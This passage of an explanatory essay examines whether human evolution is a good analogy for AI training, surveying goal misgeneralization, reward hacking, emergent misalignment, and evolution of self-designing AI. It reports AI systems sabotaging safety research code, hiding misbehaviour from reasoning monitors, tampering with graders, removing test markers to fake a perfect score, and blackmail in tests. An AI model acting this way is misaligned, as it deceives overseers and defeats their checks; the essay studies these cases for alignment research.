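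Soares and Yudkowsky then defended the strong conclusion in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) quotes the book's claim that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own, no matter how it was trained". Soares and Yudkowsky argue that nobody could easily have predicted ice cream from the selection pressures on early humans, or a peacock's tail from those on its ancestors, and that an AI's eventual preferences will be as hard to predict. In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the book's online material, they guess that today's AIs are acquiring shallow impulses, a bit like a squirrel's.

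Unpredictable preferences aren't necessarily bad, so the strong conclusion requires a further argument. The usual one is that many objectives would earn a high reward in training but only a few of them match what the developers wanted, so a match would be a matter of luck. Hubinger and colleagues make a similar argument about training environments that contain too little information to distinguish the training objective from the alternatives.

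Counting the possible objectives would settle the matter only if training were equally likely to produce each one, and it isn't. Countless curves pass through ten points on a straight line, but most curve-fitting methods will produce something close to the line. Hubinger and colleagues also expect training to favour simple objectives, but they think several wrong ones will usually be simpler than the right one. Whether they are correct depends on the model, the data and the objective, and we can't infer it from human evolution.

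### Is fitness what selection favours?

Some critics reject the first premise, saying that fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait and isn't itself what selection favours. In English woods blackened by soot, dark peppered moths left more offspring because birds overlooked them. When the air became cleaner, light moths did better. A biologist would say that selection favoured fitness throughout, even though the colour it favoured changed.

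On this view, selection gave people many separate drives, such as hunger, sexual desire, curiosity and care for infants. A person who has no children because she prefers to paint is weighing drives that her ancestors also had. Most people still want children. In a 2022 survey of adults in Michigan, the psychologists Jennifer Watling Neal and Zachary Neal found that about 22% had no children and didn't want any. If people have largely kept the drives that selection favoured, an AI whose developers consistently reward one thing might keep a drive toward it even more reliably.

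Defenders of the argument can restate its premise without claiming that evolution has a goal. *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* (2023) is a dialogue between Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI, and a critic who uses the name TekhneMakre. TekhneMakre concluded that people can't be misaligned with evolution, because evolution doesn't plan and has no preferences about the future. TekhneMakre instead proposed the term "selection-misaligned" for cases where a process selects strongly for X but produces a planner that pursues Y, and Y coincides with X only under the conditions in which the selection took place.

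The first premise then only has to be that our ancestors' traits spread because of their effects on reproduction, which few biologists would deny. TekhneMakre's evidence for the mismatch is that few men want to donate sperm, although a determined donor could have far more children than he otherwise would.

The objection corrects the idea that humans betrayed a goal that evolution had set them. It also suggests a better way to predict how an AI will behave, which is to ask which behaviour training rewarded rather than what training's single overall aim was. But it should reassure developers only slightly, because an AI could keep exactly the drives that training favoured and still do harm in new conditions. Children today have the same liking for sugar as their ancestors, for example, but it damages their teeth now that sugar is plentiful.

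### Do eight billion people count as a success?

Cannell had already attacked the second premise in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023). There are about eight billion people and only a few hundred thousand of each of the more common great apes, so humans outnumber a typical great ape species by more than 10,000 to one. He argues that if human intelligence were badly matched to reproduction, we should see it in the size of the human population. We might also find ruins left by earlier species, such as clever dinosaurs, that became too intelligent to reproduce and died out. He admits that we wouldn't be here to look if our own lineage had failed that way.

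Critics replied that selection favours variants that become more common relative to others, not large populations. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, defectors take over even as everyone has fewer offspring. The size of the human population therefore can't show that people aim at what selection favoured. Cannell answered that the exact measure doesn't matter, since humans do well on any reasonable one.

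Each side is right about a different question. The second premise is about what people aim at, so the size of the human population can't refute it. People could be numerous because they wanted comfort and security and built farms and hospitals to get them. But population size is evidence against a common use of the strong conclusion, inferring disaster from mismatch. Humans have mostly aimed at other things, and their population has still grown very large so far.

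TekhneMakre expects this success to end, because people say openly that they want things other than more copies of their DNA, and they are gaining the power to get them. Cannell thinks counting a future decline as evidence is circular. He also accepts that his comparison depends on a large population, in which individuals with odd aims tend to cancel out. A single AI taking over the world would be more like one medieval person gaining magical powers, and he gives a 50% to 90% chance that such a person's world would still contain plenty of human genes.

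An individual that doesn't maximise its own success can also be exactly what selection favours. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, imagine a lineage of identical AI agents that must choose between completing a task and following a rule. In 80% of generations, only the agents that chose the task leave copies. In the other 20%, only those that followed the rule do. Suppose each successful agent leaves three copies:

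- If every agent always chooses the task, the lineage triples each generation until the first one that rewards the rule, and then dies out.
- If half choose each action, it grows by a factor of 1.5 every generation.
- If 80% choose the task, it grows by a factor of 2.4 in some generations and shrinks to 0.6 of its size in others. Over many generations this averages out at about 1.82, the best that any fixed division can achieve.

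An agent in the best lineage succeeds only 68% of the time, while one that always chose the task would succeed 80% of the time. So selection may still have shaped the aims of an animal that passes up its best chance of offspring. The result depends on every agent facing the same conditions at once, and it doesn't explain contraception, which spread far too quickly for selection to have favoured it. But it does make the second premise harder to establish from behaviour alone.

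### Which part of AI development corresponds to evolution?

The third premise compares training with natural selection. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, also from the book's online material, says that gradient descent and natural selection both "blindly adjust inner parameters to produce a required outward behavior". Critics answer that a model's parameters and an animal's genes do different jobs. They have proposed other ways to match a model's history with an animal's, and these support different conclusions.

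| Counterpart of evolution | Counterpart of a human being | What the comparison suggests |
|---|---|---|
| One training run | The trained model | The model may pursue things that merely went along with reward in training |
| The search for good architectures and training settings | A model that goes through its own training, as a person learns during life | An AI's aims depend mostly on its own training, which developers control much more closely than evolution controls a childhood |
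| The whole field of AI research, which copies designs that work | One AI system among many | The population matters more than any one system, unless one becomes far more powerful than the rest |

Yudkowsky and Soares use the first comparison in *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, where they write that developers play the part of natural selection, not of an engineer who designs a machine from first principles. This fits how developers judge a model by its outputs and let the training procedure change its parameters.

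In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope (2023) prefers the second comparison. A comment on CuriousApe11's *natural selection vs gradient descent* similarly likens evolution to adjusting the settings of a training procedure, culture to improving the training data, and an individual's learning to training on sensory input. The AI researcher Steven Byrnes argued in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021) that people will probably write an advanced AI's learning algorithm themselves, whereas evolution found the brain's by trial and error.

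Pope uses the difference to explain why human abilities grew so suddenly:

1. An animal's brain makes an enormous number of small adjustments during its life.
2. When the animal dies, nearly everything it learned is lost, and selection makes only a slight change to the next generation's genes.
3. Once humans could pass on a great deal of knowledge through culture, each generation could start from what the last one had learned, and abilities grew much faster.
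4. Gradient descent keeps its adjustments in the parameters from the beginning, so AI training has no similar waste to eliminate.

This is a good objection to expecting a sudden jump in ability just because humans had one. However, some other animals also learn from their parents, so the second step is a matter of degree. The objection also isn't evidence about what an AI will want. Soares combined a claim about the speed of progress with a claim about goals, and evidence against one isn't evidence against the other.

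Barnett and colleagues apply the second comparison to goals. A genome contains none of what an animal learns during its life, so selection has only coarse control over what the animal will want. Gradient descent, by contrast, adjusts every connection in the network directly. They think this resembles the way a person learns, and that people often turn out as their upbringing would suggest. For example, someone raised where everyone considers lending at interest immoral will very probably think so too.

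But developers can control a network's parameters precisely without having precise control over its aims. In the maze with red doors, gradient descent can adjust every connection in the network, but the rewards are the same whether the network aims for doors or for red things. Control over the aims depends on whether the training data separate the aims that developers want from the ones they don't.

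The comparison with childhood isn't entirely reassuring either. Some children punished by their parents for lying become honest, but others become better liars. Brennan and colleagues describe an experiment by Baker and colleagues (2025) with a similar result. When training penalised models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning, strong enough pressure led them to keep misbehaving but hide it.

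Cannell defends the third comparison, arguing that researchers try many designs, copy the ones that work and combine ideas from different papers, much as selection and sex act on genes. He expects this to produce AI systems that are well aligned on the whole, even if some individual systems aren't. TekhneMakre replies that the comparison supports the original argument equally well, because researchers keep whatever looks impressive or useful from day to day, and this could produce a powerful AI without the qualities people want in the long run.

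The best comparison depends on the conclusion being drawn. All three processes favour results regardless of the aims behind them, so any of them supports the weak conclusion. The strong conclusion requires an estimate of how often and how badly aims go wrong, which depends on details that differ between the three comparisons. In *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue between two fictional characters, the pessimist says he cites human evolution because it is our only example of an outer process producing a general intelligence. That was a good reason to rely on a poor match until developers trained language models with very broad abilities. Researchers can now examine the products of training directly.

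### Can the system represent what it was trained for?

Early humans knew nothing about genes, so they couldn't have aimed at inclusive fitness unless the genome supplied the idea and some way to apply it. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a child in a world where people care only about spreading their genes. To see why she shouldn't stub her toe, she would have to work out that an injury might slightly lower her chances of reproducing twenty years later. Pain is quicker and takes much less information to specify. So selection would favour simple drives that usually led to reproduction, even if a mind devoted to fitness were possible.

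Critics conclude that the human case was unusually hard. A genome is too small to specify each of a brain's connections, let alone to ensure that the brain develops a desire for something as abstract as fitness. A language model, by contrast, is pretrained on text about honesty, helpfulness and its own kind of training, so it can already represent many of the aims developers want it to have when they begin reinforcement learning. Humans had their drives hundreds of thousands of years before they had the concept of fitness.

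A model can represent its training objective, whereas early humans had no concept of inclusive fitness. This is the most important difference between human evolution and AI training, and it counts against the strong conclusion that AI systems will end up with goals that differ from their training objective. It doesn't guarantee that the two will match, because a system can represent an aim without adopting it. Biologists understand inclusive fitness and still use contraception. Hubinger and colleagues also describe *deceptive alignment*, in which a model understands what training rewards and behaves accordingly only because doing so serves some other aim. Such a model needs a good representation of its training objective, so the knowledge that makes a match easier also makes this kind of mismatch possible.

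### Reward as the size of an update

Both sides often assume that a successfully trained system would want reward, as a human perfectly matched to selection would want descendants. The AI researcher Alex Turner questioned this in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). His argument starts from what the training procedure does with the number. In a simple form of reinforcement learning, each parameter changes by

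step size × reward × slope of the log-probability of the action taken.

Suppose a model with one parameter chooses between two answers, each with a probability of 50%. It gives the first answer and gets a reward of 1. With a step size of 1 and the usual formula for turning a parameter into a probability, the chance that it gives that answer again rises to about 62%. If the reward had been 2, the chance would have risen to about 73%. If a third answer would have received a reward of 100 but the model never tries it, that reward has no effect on the model because it never enters the calculation.

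So reward determines how strongly training reinforces what the model just did and the internal steps that led to it. The calculation doesn't add a desire for reward. Turner compared this with people, whose brains also learn from reward signals. Most people who know that heroin would strongly stimulate their reward system don't want to take it.

His argument suggests that a mismatch between a system's reward and its aims is ordinary. This weakens the case for expecting a trained AI to seize control of its own reward, and for thinking something has gone wrong if it doesn't care about reward. Developers use reward to produce a model that writes good code or gives honest answers, not one that cares about reward.

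Turner's claim is about what reward generally does, and some systems are exceptions. A program that predicts future rewards and searches for the plan with the highest total does aim at reward, because its designers built it to. Critics add that a model able to plan could work out how to get a reward it has never received, just as a person can predict the effect of a drug she has never taken. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether a language model comes to aim at its score.

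### What trained models have done

Lauro Langosco and colleagues deliberately produced a mismatch in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They trained a simulated mouse to reach cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze. When they moved the cheese, the mouse could still get through the maze, but it often ran to the corner instead of to the cheese.

Turner and others later examined a maze-solving network of this kind. They found 11 internal channels that tracked the position of the cheese, and could partly redirect the mouse by altering them. The network pursued more than one goal, depending on the maze. This case supports the weak conclusion better than human evolution does, because gradient descent produced the mismatch and researchers could examine the network's internals. It provides little evidence about how often mismatches occur, since researchers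 had chosen training mazes that made one likely.

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues found a mismatch they hadn't planned. They further trained the language model GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the reply contains an undisclosed security flaw. On eight selected questions about other subjects, the model then gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave none. The same training had almost no such effect when the users in the examples said they needed insecure code for a computer security class.

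The two sets of examples taught the model to write similar code, so what it learned depended on what the code implied about the character writing it. A later OpenAI study found that the effect was strongly controlled by a pattern of activity linked to morally dubious characters in human writing. A few hundred harmless examples were enough to reverse the effect. These results support the claim that developers can't always infer a model's aims from the criterion they trained it on. They also count against the third premise, because nothing in natural selection resembles a stock of human characters that a few thousand examples can bring out.

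In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic looked for the same effect in more realistic training. *Reward hacking* means getting a high reward in a way the developers didn't intend, for example by making a program appear to pass its tests when it doesn't work. They gave a model documents describing such tricks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training where it could cheat. The model learned to cheat and, at about the same time, began to misbehave in other ways. When they asked it to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

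They then repeated the training with the same rewards but added an instruction telling the model that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated in nearly all the tasks, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. Turner's argument would lead us to expect this, since reward reinforces whatever led to an action, and the instruction changed what cheating meant. The result is also a serious problem for arguing from evolution to training "no matter how", because one extra instruction made a large difference to the outcome and natural selection has no way to give instructions.

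Events in 2026 suggested a different kind of gap. Brennan and colleagues summarise an investigation of about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI had given cybersecurity tasks in an evaluation that summer. About 700 of them took part in an intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The investigators, from the testing organisation METR, found that much of the agents' activity went into understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them, rather than into the tasks. They also recorded agents that refused to take part, held back, or helped others without benefiting themselves.

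The argument relies on people mostly ignoring evolution's measure of success. If these agents cared about their evaluation scores, they differed from people in this respect. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish the problem of *inner alignment*, matching a system's objective to the one used in training, from that of *outer alignment*, matching the training objective to what the developers want. Contraception illustrates an inner failure, while an agent that pursues its score at the expense of the task looks more like an outer one. Human evolution can't illustrate an outer failure, since nobody chose fitness as a way to get something else. As Brennan and colleagues point out, though, the observations don't establish how the agents acquired their behaviour, so we can't be sure that training taught them to value scores.

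### Should experiments replace the analogy?

Barnett and colleagues complain that the main chapter on misaligned goals in Yudkowsky and Soares's book relies on fiction, including a conversation between two aliens watching Earth, and offers almost no experimental results. The book's online material does list real incidents. In tests, models have resorted to blackmail and cheated on coding tasks, and the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". Yudkowsky and Soares regard these incidents as signs of alien drives. Barnett and colleagues reply that blackmail, cheating and antisemitism are all human behaviour, so the incidents fit a theory of human-like drives better.

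They are right that the incidents don't show anything alien, and the link between emergent misalignment and human characters supports their view. But human-like drives aren't necessarily safe, and the weak conclusion requires only that a model's aims differ from what training was meant to produce, whether or not they are alien.

Yudkowsky and Soares also say that friendly conversation is poor evidence of a friendly system, because training continued until the model talked that way. Barnett and colleagues object that one could in this way dismiss any good behaviour. A coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but we have no reason to think so without specific evidence.

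MacDiarmid and colleagues gave the model that had learned to cheat some standard safety training, which rewarded good behaviour in conversations. Afterwards it behaved well in ordinary chats but continued to misbehave in many tasks where it acted as an agent. For that model, friendly conversation really was weak evidence of how it would act elsewhere. The researchers discovered this by testing it in both settings, and the same tests could have shown that the safety training had worked.

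## Breeding, natural selection and AI systems that design their successors

Foresight can enter an evolutionary process at two points, when variants are produced and when they are selected. Natural selection involves no foresight at either point, since mutations don't arise because they would help and nobody chose fitness as the criterion. A dog breeder uses foresight to decide which dogs will have puppies, but she still depends on chance to get the dog she wants. An engineer also uses it to decide what the next version of an engine will be like. This is directed variation, in which new variants are biased towards improvement. Both uses are possible with AI systems, since people choose what to reward and some systems now propose changes to their own code. Whoever uses foresight at either point is doing part of a designer's job, so some inferences that fail for natural selection may hold.

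### Would competition make AI systems selfish?

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that competition will subject AI systems to natural selection. As Boudry and his co-author, the philosopher Simon Friederich, present it, the argument runs:

1. There are many AI systems, and they differ from one another.
2. Some do better than others, and people keep and copy features of the successful ones. AI development therefore meets Lewontin's three conditions.
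3. Natural selection usually produces selfish creatures. Altruism evolves only in special circumstances, such as among relatives or between animals that can return a favour.
4. Those circumstances are unlikely to hold for AI systems that far surpass people.
5. Therefore advanced AI systems will tend to become selfish and seek dominance.

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions, but reply that the third step holds only for blind selection. Dogs also meet the conditions, yet many breeds are meek and obedient because people killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding. Looking after itself nearly always helps a wild animal leave offspring, but when a person decides which animals reproduce, the result depends on what that person wants.

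Boudry and Friederich also use Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea that a process can be more or less Darwinian. His scales include how accurately offspring copy their parents, how smoothly fitness changes with small changes in a trait, and how far success depends on an individual's own features rather than on luck. Boudry and Friederich place AI development far from the typical Darwinian cases. Developers borrow ideas from rival systems, so the lineages don't form a neatly branching tree. They can also replace a design wholesale, and they have some idea of what a change will do before they try it. Boudry and Friederich consider the most important difference to be that intelligent people do the selecting.

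Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction. By this standard house cats are only partly domesticated, since most choose their own mates. Boudry and Friederich regard AI systems as domesticated so far, because people decide which ones to develop and release. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by making slightly different copies of itself that competed to survive. Boudry and Friederich add that domesticated systems can still be dangerous. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for how well they kill.

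One objection is that an AI that understands how people select AI systems could hide its selfish aims. Boudry and Friederich answer that such an AI must already be selfish, so the objection assumes the selfishness it is meant to explain. They also know of no good reason to expect selfishness to build up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it.

This answer is too quick, because concealment can evolve without anyone intending it, as it did when Charles Ofria's digital organisms evolved to play dead during his test. The same could happen with AI. Suppose that chatbots that make people dependent on them keep more users, and that developers withdraw any chatbot that does this openly. The ones that do it subtly will remain. The developers' control over reproduction will have failed to keep out a trait they didn't want, even though that trait isn't selfishness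 in the ordinary sense.

Customers also do some of the selecting. Darwin distinguished methodical selection, in which a breeder has a result in mind, from unconscious selection, in which people keep the animals they like best and change the breed without meaning to. Choosing between AI products is closer to unconscious selection. Boudry and Friederich agree that competition can lead to results that no company intended, but they deny that it is blind selection. Their reply refutes the claim that selection alone makes AI systems selfish. To find out which traits competition favours, we would have to study what companies and customers reward.

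### Breeders and ecosystems

The virus researcher Viktor Müller, the AI researcher Luc Steels and the theoretical biologist Eörs Szathmáry drew a similar distinction in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in April 2026. They wrote about "evolvable AI", meaning AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. (Valiant uses "evolvable" differently.) In the abstract, reproduced in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, they separate "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the fitness criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment.

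They think such systems could evolve much faster than animals. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, evolvable AI could pass on what it had learned and improve itself by design, without waiting for useful mutations. Bacteria can pick up useful genes from one another. Stuff reports their suggestion that a language model could go further by predicting which abilities it needs to survive and copy itself, then finding code that provides them. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* quotes their warning that evolvable AI might be dangerous long before it reached human-level intelligence. The trio want the reproduction of AI systems to stay under complete, centralised human control.

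In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry equates the breeder scenario with domestication and the ecosystem scenario with "going feral", which happens when an animal escapes and chooses its own mates again. He notes that the evolutionary methods AI developers use today fit the breeder scenario, because people define the tests and control reproduction at each stage. PNAS then published a condensed version of his arguments as a letter in July 2026. He agreed that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be a serious threat, but called the trio's view of how close we are to it "overstated".

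In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) appeal to the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The principle is a reason to prepare before the question is settled, but it isn't evidence about how near the danger is. To judge which measures are cost-effective, we also need some idea of how likely the damage is.

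Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the distinction between breeders and ecosystems useful but say that regulators can't apply it without something to measure. Lewontin's conditions suggest testing whether a system can copy itself without permission, whether the copies keep any changes it has made, and whether those changes affect how many further copies survive. Most computer viruses would pass only the first test. They have no source of variation, so they don't evolve.

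### Training as selective breeding

Boudry and Friederich compare breeding with the choice of which AI systems to build and release. A critic of Yudkowsky and Soares has proposed that training a single model also resembles selective breeding more than natural selection. Developers choose the text a model learns from, the tasks it practises and the behaviour that earns a reward, much as breeders choose where dogs live and which ones have puppies. Dogs don't try to have as many descendants as possible, but breeding still suited them to the homes and farms where people kept them, and most get on well with people. On this view, a trained model should likewise be judged by whether it does what its developers wanted, not by whether it tries to maximise reward.

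The comparison with breeding reflects the fact that developers choose what to select for, which the argument from human evolution leaves out. It also suggests how selecting for one trait can produce another that nobody wanted. Breeders who selected pugs for flat faces got dogs that struggle to breathe. In Sober's terms, there was selection for flat faces and selection of the bad airways that came with them. Similarly, a developer who rewards answers that users enjoy may get a model that agrees with a user's delusions.

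Breeding is a poor guide to how training changes a model. A breeder who wants calmer dogs has to wait for a calmer puppy to be born by chance, whereas gradient descent makes a targeted change to every parameter. A language model can also describe its developers' intentions in detail, while a dog's genome contains no concept of what people want from a dog. The critic counts both differences as reasons for optimism about training. But precise updates help only if the training criterion is right. If raters prefer confident wrong answers, gradient descent will train the model to give them, and will do so more efficiently than breeding could.

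The critic concedes that a model that understands what people want needn't act on it, and that a superintelligent animal with a dog's mind might be dangerous, for instance if it replaced us with owners who gave it more attention. They also concede that nothing in dog breeding would lead us to expect emergent misalignment, in which training a model on insecure code changed how it behaved elsewhere. They conclude that no analogy can replace experiments on the models themselves.

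Developers also breed models more literally. They merge trained models by averaging their parameters, and they train new models on the output of old ones. In *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, Gilestro (2026) compares merging to sexual reproduction and training on a single parent's output to asexual reproduction. The developers decide which models to merge, how to test the offspring and how much real data to add in each generation.

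These choices can make a lineage lose abilities that nobody selected against. When Gilestro repeatedly trained an image-generating network on its own output, it went from producing thirty kinds of image to one within fifteen generations. Rare kinds disappear because each generation is trained on only a limited sample of the previous one's output, as rare surnames die out in small villages. When real images made up about 10% of the training data, the network kept producing all thirty kinds.

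In his simplest model, the number of real examples matters more than their share of the data. As long as real examples are a minority, *m* of them per generation preserve about 2*m*/(2*m* + 1) of the original diversity. One example preserves two-thirds and ten preserve 95%. A particular rare ability is harder to protect. If it appears in one real example in 10,000, even 10,000 real examples have only a 63% chance of including it. A breeder who wants to keep such an ability has to know about it and add examples of it.

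### When a language model writes the variants

In several recent systems, a language model does the job that mutation does in natural selection. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) works on programs, and the Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) works on AI agents that rewrite their own code. AIDE² (2026), an AI research agent, also repeatedly changes its own code and tests the result. They follow roughly the same loop:

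1. People supply a starting program and a test that gives any program a score.
2. A language model reads an existing program and writes a changed version.
3. A computer runs the new version and scores it.
4. The system keeps promising versions and uses them as starting points for further changes.

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, see the same principle in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI announced a proposed solution on 8 September 2026. By its account, about 10,000 AI agents worked in parallel, shared partial results and built on the promising ones, reaching the proposed solution in about 88 hours, or roughly a century of work for a single agent. The system then took 17 hours to write the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

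In such a system, people use foresight when they write the test, because they have a use for the winning program in mind. The language model can also use foresight when it writes a change. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose words to fit a rhyme it had already represented, and a model may likewise add a function because later code will need it. The fourth step of the loop has no foresight, because it compares scores that programs have already received, just as natural selection acts on offspring that animals have already had. So each change may have a designer even though nobody has planned what the programs will be like a hundred generations later.

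Saying that an AI system designed its successor implies that the system may have represented what the change was for, but not that it can explain the change correctly. A model may describe its own methods wrongly, as Claude did when it said it had added two numbers by carrying the one. Unlike a human programmer, an agent that rewrites its own code is also not separate from its product.

The people who write a test can also be wrong about what it measures. One descendant in the Darwin Gödel Machine was supposed to stop claiming that it had used software tools when it hadn't. The test detected these false claims using special markers in the agent's records. The descendant removed the markers and got a perfect score. We can't tell from the score whether a model planned this or made a change that happened to work, so we would have to look at how it came to make the change. Lean's proof checks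 are much harder to game in this way, although people still have to confirm that the theorem checked is the one they meant.

### Why successors need not be fitter

*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) shows that selection alone doesn't guarantee that AI systems that design their own successors will get steadily better. In the model, each program designs successors, which may be nothing like it. People decide how much computing power goes to each program's descendants, and this amount is the program's fitness. But people don't control the designs, much as a breeder can't control which puppies are born.

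Suppose each program designs exactly one successor, and each successor has half the fitness of the one before. Fitness falls towards zero, and selection can't prevent it because there is never a second program to choose. Fisher's theorem doesn't rule this out, since it leaves out the changes between parents and offspring. In animals those changes are usually small, but an AI system could produce a completely different successor in one step.

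A program's own fitness is also a poor guide to how much its line will grow. Suppose program A has a fitness of 3 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while program B has a fitness of 1 and all its descendants have a fitness of 2. After ten generations, A's line has grown by a factor of 3 and B's by a factor of 2<sup>9</sup>, or 512. Harris therefore measures a line's long-run success by its average growth factor per generation, which approaches 1 for A and 2 for B.

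He then proves that fitness does approach the highest value the programs can reach if fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least some fixed chance, *η*, of producing a "locked" copy of itself. A locked copy makes only further copies with the same fitness. He calls the second condition *η-locking*.

Locking works because it prevents the population from losing a good design. Suppose a program reaches a fitness of 2 and every new program it designs is useless. Its locked copies still double every generation. Relative to a line with fitness 1.8, they grow by a factor of 2/1.8 per generation, or nearly 200-fold in 50 generations. A weaker condition would be to give every program some chance of a successor at least as fit as itself, but this isn't enough because average fitness could then rise and fall for ever.

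High fitness is good for people only if it correlates with what they want. Harris considers programs that gain fitness both by being useful and by deceiving the people who evaluate them. If usefulness can add at most 10 units of fitness and deception at most 3, a program reaches the maximum of 13 only by being as useful and as deceptive as possible. With locking and a limit on fitness, the population approaches that maximum. As with Ofria's organisms, this can happen without any intention to deceive, as long as deception helps a program's line grow.

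The result depends on assuming that usefulness and deception add together to give a program's fitness, and that programs can improve at one without affecting the other. If each unit of fitness gained by deception reduced usefulness by two units, the fittest program wouldn't deceive at all. The model also leaves out communication and merging between AI systems, and programs that change their strategy in response to people. So the proof shows how selection could favour deception, but not how likely this is.

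Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective tests, such as performance on a well-defined computing task, instead of human judgement. This would remove the advantage of deceiving human evaluators, but he acknowledges that programs could still exploit flaws in the tests. The Darwin Gödel Machine's descendant did so by removing the markers.

### How much faster is directed search?

Lo and Zhao compare three kinds of evolution in the same simple model. Each individual chooses between two actions, and only those that choose the successful one have offspring. A lineage grows fastest if it divides its members between the actions in proportion to how often each succeeds, as in the model of task-completing and rule-following agents by Brennan, Lo and Zhao. At first the first action succeeds 40% of the time, and nearly every individual belongs to a lineage that divides itself accordingly. When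 that rate changes to 60%, one individual in 10,000 already belongs to a lineage suited to the new odds.

In Darwinian evolution, behaviour never changes within a lineage, so the population adapts only as the rare lineage spreads. In Lamarckian evolution, named after the biologist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, individuals also pass on what they learn. Here, each generation's learning closes 10% of the gap between the old behaviour and the best one. In agent-directed evolution, individuals first generate variants that each close a random fraction of the gap, up to half. An evaluator picks the best variant, and learning then closes 10% of the remaining gap.

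Lo and Zhao measured how long each population took to cut its loss of growth to 1% of the initial loss, averaged over 200,000 simulations.

| Kind of evolution | Generations needed |
|---|---|
| Darwinian | 145 |
| Lamarckian | 22 |
| Agent-directed, one variant | 6.2 |
| Agent-directed, ten variants | 3.9 |

Much of the delay in the Darwinian population comes from the time a rare lineage takes to become common. The model has no mutation, so the population would never adapt if no member had the right behaviour at the start.

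Whether Lamarckian or Darwinian evolution is faster depends on how well individuals learn. If learning closed less than about 7.8% of the gap in each generation, Lamarckian evolution would be slower in the long run, because learning makes the two lineages more alike and leaves selection with less to act on. The advantage of agent-directed evolution comes partly from assuming that every variant moves in the right direction and only the distance varies. A language model's changes to a program often make it worse, so we can't apply these figures to real AI systems.

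The evaluator sets the direction, and Lo and Zhao also work out what happens when it favors the wrong result. Suppose the best division is 60:40 but the evaluator rates variants higher the closer they are to 50:50. The agents then approach 50:50 as quickly as they would have approached 60:40. Generating more variants gets them there sooner, and their ratings keep improving along the way.

In the model, natural selection eventually corrects the mistake, because the rare lineage with the right behaviour still has more offspring on average. But its advantage is now only about 2% per generation, so it needs roughly 460 generations to grow from one in 10,000 to half the population. If the evaluator's target were 55:45, it would need about 1,800 generations. A smaller error in the target does less harm but takes longer to correct. Correction also requires that some individuals have kept the right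 behaviour, and that reproduction depends on real success rather than the evaluator's score. Developers who copy whichever system scores best on their own test have neither safeguard unless they check the results independently.

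## Experiments on how such metaphors affect readers

A misleading metaphor does harm only if readers believe what it wrongly suggests. Someone who reads that evolution designed the human hand may take "designed" as a figure of speech. Researchers can test how readers interpret a metaphor by giving similar groups texts that differ only in their wording, then asking everyone the same questions.

### Explaining evolution by wants and needs

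Legare, Lane and Evans (2013), in *Anthropomorphizing Science*, tested how wording affected 88 children aged 5 to 12. They used stories that explained how animals had changed over time by what the animals wanted, by what they needed to survive, or by natural selection. The researchers then looked at which evolutionary ideas the children accepted and used to explain the change. Stories about wants were the least likely to lead to an accurate explanation. Stories about needs helped about as much as stories about natural selection.

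The result for needs is surprising because Kelemen, Emmons and colleagues (2014), in *Young Children Can Be Taught Basic Natural Selection Using a Picture-Storybook Intervention*, give as a classic misconception the idea that giraffes evolved long necks because they needed to reach high leaves. They add that the mistake is to think that effort, or a force called "Evolution", transforms individual giraffes, not to notice that long necks are useful. Children who hear that giraffes needed food may still wonder how their necks got longer, while those who hear that giraffes wanted longer necks may think they already have the answer. This could explain the difference, although the experiment didn't test it.

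Kampourakis (2020), in *Students’ “teleological misconceptions” in evolution education*, also defends some talk of purpose. Explanations by natural selection always refer to what a trait does, so saying that bats have sonar because it finds insects isn't in itself a mistake. He thinks teachers should worry instead about the "design stance", an intuitive perception of design in nature that doesn't depend on being religious.

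There is some evidence against telling children that animals evolved a trait because they wanted it. It is weaker evidence against the metaphors "designer" and "programmer", because the stories were about animals, which do want things. Children may find it easier to believe that a giraffe wants a longer neck than that a gene wants anything.

### A storybook without purpose language

Kelemen and colleagues wrote a ten-page picture book that explains natural selection without mentioning purposes or intentions. It is about pilosas, imaginary mammals that catch insects with their trunks, which are wide in some pilosas and thin in others. When the climate changes, the insects move into deep, narrow tunnels where only thin trunks can reach them. Pilosas with thin trunks eat better, live longer and have more young, which inherit thin trunks, until nearly all pilosas have them.

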